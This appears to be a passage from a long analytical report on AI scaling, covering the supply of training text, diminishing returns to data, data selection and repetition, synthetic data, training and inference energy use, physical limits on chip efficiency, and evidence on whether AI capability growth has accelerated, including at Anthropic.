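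The number of exposures a model needs isn't fixed either. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared language models trained on the same text and found that most did about equally well on common facts but differed on rare ones. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models trained on 10 million words with models of the same size trained on 100 million. The models trained on more text handled rare words better, even when a word appeared equally often in both datasets, presumably because they could interpret more of the surrounding text. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts. All scored lower than on a standard test, by up to 20 points, but the gap was smaller for the larger models. Increasing dataset and model size can therefore help more than the slope for a single concept suggests.

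A model would need far more data if it had to see every combination of things, since 4,029 concepts make about 8.1 million pairs. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on photographs whose combinations of objects never occurred in its training data. It did nearly as well on these as on familiar combinations, and the frequencies of the separate objects predicted its accuracy. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a larger drop. They generated 200,000 images that each paired a familiar object with something else, and accuracy was 14 points lower for the most unusual pairings than for the most usual. Larger models only reduced the gap from 14.8 points to 13.4. Generated images can contain much odder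 pairings than real photographs do, which may explain why the two studies differ. Their results suggest that models are somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar combinations but don't have to learn each pair from scratch.

### How much text a larger training run needs

For language models, the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives a simple estimate of the text required. A model trained on *D* tokens then has *D*/20 parameters, so its training compute *C* is about 6D²/20, and therefore

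D = √(20C / 6)

Ten times the compute requires √10, or about 3.2, times as much text. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times the compute, the text needed also grows exponentially with the number of gains, but by a much smaller factor per gain.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared this demand with the supply in *Will we run out of data?* In 2024, they revised their estimate of the text on the indexed web to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text was good enough to use after removing duplicates, but that training on it repeatedly could be equivalent to having up to five times as much. With these adjustments, they estimated an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

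| Training compute (FLOP) | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter | Compared with the effective stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion tokens | 5% |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 14% |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 46% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | all of it |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 8,200 trillion | 20 times |

The last row is a million times GPT-4's compute. Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. For the same compute, using five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which would bring the date forward by about a year.

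Earlier warnings of a data shortage were premature. *Will scaling work?* (December 2023), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic expects high-quality text to run out in 2024, and estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more data than existed. By the formula above, 10³⁵ FLOP would need about 1,400 times the effective stock in the later estimate. The compute figure has held up less well than the data figure, since models in 2026, trained with many orders of magnitude less compute, carry out research tasks that take people days. Forecasters may also have counted too little text as high quality. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that well-filtered web pages can train better models than hand-picked sources.

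The year 2028, the central estimate for when the stock of training data runs out, is still to come. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, each of those models needed at most about 18 trillion tokens by the Chinchilla rule, or 41 trillion with five times as many tokens per parameter. Both figures are a tenth of the stock or less. A company whose training runs stay this small has years before it runs out of data, but one that multiplies its pretraining compute by a hundred would be close to the limit.

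### Why returns to data diminish

Some facts and skills come up far more often in text than others. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that this explains why loss falls as a power law. They suppose that a model learns skills in separate pieces, starting with the ones it needs most often, and that the frequencies of the pieces follow a power law.

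Suppose the *k*th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, and a model learns a skill once it has appeared a certain number of times in the training text. With a thousand times the text, the model can learn skills a thousand times rarer. That takes it 100 times further down the list, because 100^1.5 is 1,000. The skills it still lacks come up a tenth as often in total. If every missing skill adds the same amount to the loss each time it is needed, the reducible loss also falls to a tenth.

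| Text | Skills learned | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 21,500 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |

The loss falls here with an exponent of one third, close to the 0.37 for data in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The number of skills grows much faster than the loss falls, multiplying by 4.6 for every tenfold increase in text. Most of the new skills are rare, so they reduce the average loss only slightly, but a skill that is rare in web text, such as proving new theorems, can still be valuable.

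Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that skills in real language models have roughly the frequencies their theory predicts. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have a different explanation, which depends on how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, as n^(−β). When a model learns from *P* tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√P, so the greatest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Looking further back reduces the uncertainty about the next token, and the part that more context can still remove shrinks as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

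reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The team measured γ and β for simple stories and for Wikipedia articles. They used these values, with no further fitting, to predict the slopes they then found when they trained small models on each. If the formula holds at larger scales, the exponent comes from the language itself, and better models of the same general kind would not change it.

Neither theory is settled. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which loss followed a power law even though the data, such as random walks on a network, contained no obvious one. The exact mechanism matters less for forecasts than whether anyone can change the exponent.

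### Choosing what to train on

Diminishing returns mean that much of the data repeats what a model already knows, so a developer might do better by choosing examples carefully. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) calculates the improvement for a perceptron, one of the simplest learning machines, which sorts examples into two classes. When the perceptron trains on random examples, its error falls in inverse proportion to their number. When it trains only on the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary between the classes, its error can fall much faster. If the selection also becomes stricter as the pool of available examples grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number used for training, and each new example adds a constant amount of information.

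This requires an almost perfect way to rank examples by difficulty. In the theory, the ranking comes from a rough first model, and it gets worse as the angle between that model's boundary and the true one grows. At 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Beyond these limits, the error follows a power law again. Choosing hard examples also backfires when data are scarce, because a model that hasn't learned the basics does better with easy ones.

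Real image models did beat a power law over part of the range. But on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the best methods could discard only about 20% of the images without hurting performance, and most methods tested did worse. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the exponential gains should appear.

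Even a perfect ranking would do little to relieve a shortage of text, because the exponential curve counts only the examples kept after selection, and the pool they come from has to keep growing. Selection mainly saves compute. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, between reaching the same result sooner and reaching a better one. In that analysis, selection improves the final result only if the training data differ from what the model will see in use. When the two matched, five methods for mixing sources of text gave an average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.66 and 20.17, compared with 19.71 for equal shares.

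Small, carefully chosen datasets can still have a large effect late in training. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) cites two projects, LIMO and s1, in which a compact set of hard, valid examples greatly improved a model's reasoning. Those models had already been pretrained, so the examples probably drew out existing abilities.

With enough compute, filtering the text may even be a mistake. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the whole sample after many passes through it. They even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order, because such documents still show which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues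 extrapolate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. If so, text that is useless today becomes useful as training runs grow, and the estimate that only 10% to 40% of the web is usable is too low for very large runs. But 10³⁰ FLOP is 20 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to run out, so this would come too late to prevent a shortage.

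### Getting more from the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the standard formula for this, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. If *U* is the amount of unique text and *R* the number of extra passes, the repeated text is worth as much as

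U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

tokens of fresh text, where R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With R* = 15, an illustrative value, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text and sixteen are worth 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that Muennighoff's formula is too optimistic about repeated data. Too much repetition makes a model worse, because it starts to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The damage grows faster than the number of passes and is greatest for large models with little data. Their own formula adds a penalty for this damage, and often gives a larger model with fewer passes. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, for example, Muennighoff's formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, which resulted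 in a perplexity of 19.3. The new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which resulted in a better perplexity of 17.7.

Much of the damage can be avoided by raising weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. Raising it to ten times the usual level cut the penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second technique, in which the model also trains on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also found that a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla formula treats the effects of model size and the amount of data as separate, so it is a poor guide once developers start to run out of text.

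In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how far such methods could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay. They also used ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained models. All the losses below except the first are estimates of what each recipe would approach with unlimited compute.

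| Recipe | Loss on 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Usual methods, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 |
| Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles of ever larger models | 3.17 |

The usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. An ensemble that the team actually trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual methods would with 3.75 times as much text. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained on the output of an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of its advantage.

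When the team repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.23 or 0.24 under every training recipe. Better recipes therefore reduced the data needed by a constant fraction but did not change the shape of the curve, as one would expect if the exponent comes from the language. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 19 times as much text.

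A constant saving helps for only a limited time. Kim and colleagues put growth at 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. By the Chinchilla rule, fourfold compute needs twice the text, so a 5.17-fold saving would cover about 2.4 years of growth in compute. This assumes that a result from 200 million tokens holds for trillions, which nobody has shown.

### New text and practice

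Other sources of human data are limited too. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and private messages contain about as much text as high estimates of the indexed web, but that using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate privacy. Paying people to write isn't practical either, because ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

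Models produce text much more cheaply than people do. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on model output can lose the rarer parts of human writing, and its text becomes more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Kim and colleagues improved on a 300-million-parameter model by training a new one of the same size on the original text plus text the first model had written. The added text contained no new information about the world, so the gain must have come from better use of the original text.

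Synthetic data can teach a model something new when a program can check it. A proof checker or a set of software tests rejects the model's mistakes, so the remaining examples are better than its usual output. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. Patel's believer expected language models to improve in the same way once they were right at least one time in a hundred, while the sceptic objected that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. Since then, reasoning models have made large gains in mathematics and programming by practising on problems with checkable answers, although researchers still dispute how many of the abilities are new. Compute and the supply of good problems now limit progress on these tasks more than the supply of human text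 does.

Practice may still have diminishing returns for a similar reason. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds that how often board positions occur in AlphaZero's games also follows a power law, with a few positions appearing constantly and most hardly ever. A system that makes its own data can therefore keep meeting situations it already handles well. Programs also can't check the answers for much of what people want from general AI, such as sound judgement in a business dispute.

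### The comparison with human learners

People learn from far less text than language models do. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That is about 120,000 times as much as the larger training set in *LongTail-Swap*, which has 100 million words and is meant to be comparable to a child's exposure to language. Patel's sceptic estimates that a model trains on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input and complains that it gains little from it. A model could know the name of Tom Cruise's mother and still fail to name her son when given only her name. The sceptic thinks a system that needs so much data isn't generalising, and that more data won't fix this.

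The believer answers that people don't start from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years and the genome carries the result. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to contain anything like a library of facts. Evolution must have supplied mostly a good way of learning, and if researchers found something comparable, models might need far less text too.

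The believer's other reply is that most of the text is junk that adds little to the abilities people care about. The comparison also leaves out breadth, since no person learns dozens of languages along with law, medicine and programming. But breadth doesn't explain why a small model needs hundreds of exposures to learn one invented fact, when a person might remember it after hearing it once or twice. Models can use a new fact immediately if it is in the prompt, so the inefficiency is mainly in how training stores facts.

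The human example doesn't show whether more efficient learning has a better exponent or only starts from a better position on the same curve. Part of the advantage may come from choosing what to learn next. A child who doesn't understand something can ask, or try it and see what happens, whereas a model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next. Villalobos and colleagues think that models will probably have to learn from the world this way to go beyond what people already know.

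## Whether capability needs exponentially more energy

The energy a training run uses depends on its compute and on how efficient the chips are:

energy = number of operations / operations per joule

If equal gains in capability need exponentially more compute, they also need exponentially more energy on the same chips. In practice, energy use grows more slowly because chips do more operations per joule each year and better methods reach the same result with fewer operations.

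### The energy in one training run

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. The table gives the energy for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about the size of recent frontier runs according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

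| Step | Energy so far |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations at the H100's peak efficiency | 20 GWh |
| The chips do only 40% of the work they could | 50 GWh |
| The servers draw 1.82 times the power of their chips | 90 GWh |
| Cooling and the building's other needs add 8% | 98 GWh |

The calculation assumes the 40% figure and that chips draw full power while they wait for data. At the 20% that Dan Fu describes, the run would take about 195 GWh. For newer Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 2.44 at peak load instead of roughly 2, which would raise the total to 121 GWh. 100 GWh is a fair round number, but it could easily be off by a factor of two.

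That would power about 9,000 American households for a year, at Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day per household. A developer with 29,000 H100s would need about 40 megawatts for 100 days.

Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that share is typical, developing a model whose final run uses 100 GWh takes more than 400 GWh in total.

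### How fast the energy grows

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the leading AI chips have become 40% more energy-efficient each year. A broader set of chips improved by 26% a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 40%, the energy per run grows about 3.2-fold a year (4.5 / 1.4).

Power grows more slowly than energy if training runs get longer. Epoch AI expects their length to grow by 10–20% a year, down from 26–50%, because developers don't want to wait much more than 100 days for a model. If energy grows 3.2-fold a year and run length grows 15%, power would grow 2.8-fold a year (3.2 / 1.15), compared with 2.2-fold historically. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030 (EPRI, *Scaling Intelligence*, 2025).

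The record so far suggests slower growth. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 to show that the largest run's power has grown about twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020, or about 1.6-fold a year, to just over 100 megawatts. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would draw around a gigawatt or less. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so the data may miss some large runs. But slow growth would fit Kaplan's account that most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs were small.

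Data centres have grown faster than the training runs in Poleg's chart. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, growing 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A company can use a bigger site for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving paying customers without making any one training run much larger.

At Epoch AI's rates, compute takes about a year and a half to rise tenfold. Chips become 1.7 times as efficient in that time, so energy use rises only sixfold. If better methods also make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and each tenfold rise in effective compute takes only 2.8 times the energy. Equal steps in capability still need exponentially more energy in that case, but the factor per step is much smaller.

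The energy needed for a fixed level of capability falls at the same time. Each year, methods become three times as efficient and chips become 40% more efficient, which together divide the energy needed by 4.2. The table starts from a frontier run that uses 100 GWh.

| Year | Energy to match the first model | Energy for the newest frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 GWh | 100 GWh |
| 1 | 24 GWh | 320 GWh |
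| 2 | 5.7 GWh | 1,030 GWh |
| 3 | 1.3 GWh | 3,320 GWh |

People who say AI needs less and less energy and those who say it needs more and more can therefore both be right, because they are describing different columns. The first column may fall less steeply than shown if some methods save much less compute in small runs than in large ones.

### What the grid has to supply

Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), slightly more than 1.5% of the world's total. The example run would use about a five-thousandth of this (1 TWh is 1,000 GWh). The report projects about 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* in November gave roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

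AI accounts for much of the growth. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres. Spencer and Singh expect use at AI-focused centres to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh, or nearly half of the total for all data centres. This implies that AI-focused centres used around 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of that year's total.

Epoch AI uses a different method and gets a higher figure. It estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, or 263 TWh over a full year. The two figures may not conflict, because chips don't all run at full power all year and some sit outside AI-focused centres. Epoch AI considers more than 100 gigawatts plausible by 2030, so both organisations expect roughly a tripling.

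If AI's electricity triples in five years and chips keep improving by 40% a year, the world's AI compute grows about 16-fold. The compute used in a training run would grow about a thousandfold over the same period if it quadrupled every year. But a 100 GWh run uses less than a thousandth of AI's electricity today. Five years of fourfold growth would raise that share to about 4%, so the world's total supply wouldn't stop one company from scaling at that rate until 2030. Supply would be tighter if several companies did the same, since each would also need electricity to run experiments and serve customers.

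The difficulty before 2030 is getting power and equipment to a site in time. These are the waits that Spencer and Singh report:

| What a developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| New chip factory | about 2 years |

In 2025, limited capacity for packaging, the last stage of making a chip, held back production of AI hardware. Then high-bandwidth memory ran short, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027. Analysts it cites think current memory production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and considers power grids a tighter bottleneck than chips.

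Plans are a poor guide to what developers will build. By January 2026, data centres and other large users had asked to connect more than 230 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid, whose record demand was 85 gigawatts, but many of those projects will never be built.

The price of electricity matters much less than the wait for it. Spencer and Singh put the cost of a leading AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. Running one kilowatt continuously for five years at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $6,600. Paying double for power would raise the total cost by only about an eighth, so many developers are willing to build their own gas plants. Ostrovsky says xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days with gas turbines. Supplying power reliably this way is harder, because on-site plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre demands.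 Epoch AI has described how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites to avoid depending on any single grid connection.

### Energy per answer and per task

A model is trained once, but it uses energy every time it answers. Companies have disclosed figures of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini and 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, according to Spencer and Singh. Epoch AI independently estimates about 0.3 Wh. Mytton warns in *Energy use of AI inference* that the companies' numbers are hard to compare because they cover different workloads and equipment. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message, for example, includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

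At 0.3 Wh each, about 330 billion answers use as much energy as a 100 GWh training run. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and at that rate it would produce that many answers in a little over four months. In 2025 Epoch AI thought AI's power was split about equally between training, experiments and use. A year later, Spencer and Singh judged that the balance had shifted decisively towards use.

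Short text answers can't explain that shift. Even at 1 Wh each, which is a high estimate, ten billion a day would use 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025. Spencer and Singh estimate that a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 0.05 Wh for a plain text answer and about 50 Wh for a moderate agentic task with written reasoning, counting only the chips. Ten billion such tasks a day would use more than 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

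The 50 Wh figure is calculated from token counts for a task with only four to six model calls, and a job that takes an agent hours could use many times more. The companies that publish figures for single prompts haven't said how they will split their planned capacity between training, video, agents and other uses. This makes it hard to forecast how much energy more capable agents will need.

Energy efficiency is also improving quickly. Google reported that its energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and the IEA says the energy for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, argues that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large-scale systems run. But greater efficiency also encourages people to use AI more and to give it longer tasks, so total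 energy use can rise even as the energy needed for a given task falls. This effect is known as the Jevons paradox.

### How far chips can improve

Dettmers thinks chips have nearly stopped improving. Spencer and Singh are more hopeful, but they also say the yearly gains of 30% to 40% in performance per watt are slowing. Stacking memory on processors and linking chips with light instead of electrical signals could help, since moving data takes a growing share of the energy.

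Physics sets a floor under ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2

*k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At its peak, an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, 250 million times as much. But one operation erases many bits, because the circuits that multiply and add produce intermediate results and discard them. If it erases 2,500 bits, an illustrative figure, the H100 uses 100,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves room for five tenfold improvements in efficiency.

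Silicon will probably stop well short of the Landauer limit. A transistor that switched at that minimum energy would make constant errors from random heat, and chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors. If reliable silicon needs 100 times the minimum, again an illustration, three tenfold improvements remain, which would take about 20 years at 40% a year or about 30 years at 26%.

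Computing with shorter numbers lowers the minimum energy because it erases fewer bits, but there is little left to gain. Cooling a chip also lowers the minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves. A computer that never erased anything could in principle go below the minimum, but today's AI chips don't work this way.

| Source of further compute | Possible increase | Tenfold steps |
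|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity grows as the IEA projects to 2030 | 3-fold | 0.5 |
| AI uses all the electricity the world now generates | about 200-fold | 2.3 |
| Silicon reaches 100 times the Landauer minimum | 1,000-fold | 3 |
| Chips reach the Landauer minimum | 100,000-fold | 5 |

Three tenfold steps from better silicon chips and 2.3 from more electricity add up to 5.3, so total AI compute could rise about 200,000-fold, but only if AI used all the electricity the world now produces. The chip rows use the H100 as their baseline, and the newest chips have probably already achieved about half a step of that gain.

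A single training run has more room to grow because it starts from such a small share of the total. On H100s, a run with a million times GPT-4's compute would use 19,500 TWh, about 60% of the world's yearly electricity. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year for ten more years, the run would use about 670 TWh, still more than all data centres used in 2025. With chips a thousand times as efficient as the H100, it would use about 20 TWh, which could be supplied. So on energy alone, an increase of that size is probably decades away rather than impossible.

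### The brain's twenty watts

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't have to take much power. By age 30, a brain has used about 5 megawatt-hours. The example training run uses about 19,000 times as much, or 4.3 orders of magnitude more.

The comparison overstates the machine's disadvantage in some ways. It leaves out the energy used in the brain's evolution, just as the figure for a training run leaves out failed experiments. One trained model can also serve many people. If 100 million people use a model that took 100 GWh to train, the training energy comes to one kilowatt-hour per person, about as much as a brain uses in two days.

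The gap mostly disappears when a model is in use. A 0.3 Wh answer takes as much energy as a brain uses in 54 seconds, and few people could write a good 100-word reply in that time. The 50 Wh agentic task takes as much as a brain uses in two and a half hours. These comparisons count only the brain, and a person's whole body uses about 100 watts at rest.

The brain's advantage is therefore mostly in learning, and it could come from better hardware or from learning methods that need fewer operations. Suppose a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a guess that could be 100 times too high or too low. In 30 years it would do about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth as many as the training run, at about 1/180 of the energy per operation. Roughly half of the 4.3 steps would then come from better methods and half from better hardware. If the true figure is 100 times higher, nearly all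 of the advantage is in the hardware, and engineers would have to build something quite unlike today's chips to match it. If it is 100 times lower, the brain's hardware is hardly more efficient than an H100 data centre, and better learning methods could close most of the gap on existing chips.

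## Whether capability over time has risen steadily or sped up

If returns are logarithmic and effective compute grows by the same factor every year, a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should rise in a straight line. If the line bends upwards, developers may be adding inputs faster, a new method may be getting more out of those inputs, or AI may have started to speed up its own development. The first two can make the line steeper for a while, but only the third is a reason to expect it to keep getting steeper.

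### The best scores since 2023

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning. The best reasoning models, starting with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, have gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning.

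The table shows the record over time, using some of the models that set it. The last score comes from the 11 November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11 |
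| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 22 |

The pace varies so much from row to row that the size of the speed-up depends on the starting point. The index hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. In the year before, the gain was about 7 points, based on the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on an earlier version of the index. A pace of 14 points a year is double that gain, but ten times the gain in the slow year.

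The latest pace is uncertain too. GPT-5.5 Pro's score has a 90% interval about six points wide. If Claude Fable 5.2's interval is similarly wide, the pace between the two models could be about 15 to 30 points a year. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached only about 169 by November. In September the highest score on Epoch AI's database page, *Models*, was 166. The newsletter lists the previous record as 169, so re-estimated scores may account for part of the recent rise.

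### Eight curves tested on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures more formally for a speed-up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could break once, at whichever date best fit the data. A third consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five bent upwards, and the steepest was a hyperbola. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon already means that the time horizon, in minutes, grows exponentially.

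A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the next six months. Then they added one more release and repeated the test. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster, and the main conclusions held in all four.

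The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The pair of lines predicted best across the three, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. For WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 differs because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for a break could have missed one. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

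The researchers already knew that reasoning models had pulled ahead when they chose the pair of lines, which gave it an advantage over the alternatives. Several upward-bending curves also did well on each measure, and the choice between the lines and a curve greatly affects forecasts. Suppose the pace doubled from 7 to 14 points a year over two years. With the pair of lines, it would then stay at 14, whereas with a hyperbola it would reach 22 after one more year and 41 after two. The latest pace in the table is 22, but its error range makes this weak evidence for the hyperbola.

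### Anthropic's steeper line

The feedback loop, if it exists, should appear first inside an AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking for it at Anthropic. The team studied the scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

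The main evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Scores now rise 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. Lorica reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

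Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up Anthropic's competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The published chart can also be read in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with different trend lines. One version, which fits the points quite well, has a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. A larger model can raise the level once without making later progress faster, so the jump shouldn't count towards a lasting speed-up. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double. The error bars are wide enough that the true scores might even lie on one straight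 line.

AI assistance also isn't the only possible cause. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a factor other than AI.

In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation and argues that the 2024 speed-up was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled, so each company has sped up once. Nobody credits OpenAI's speed-up to AI coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's could likewise come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which on this account arrived there a year later.

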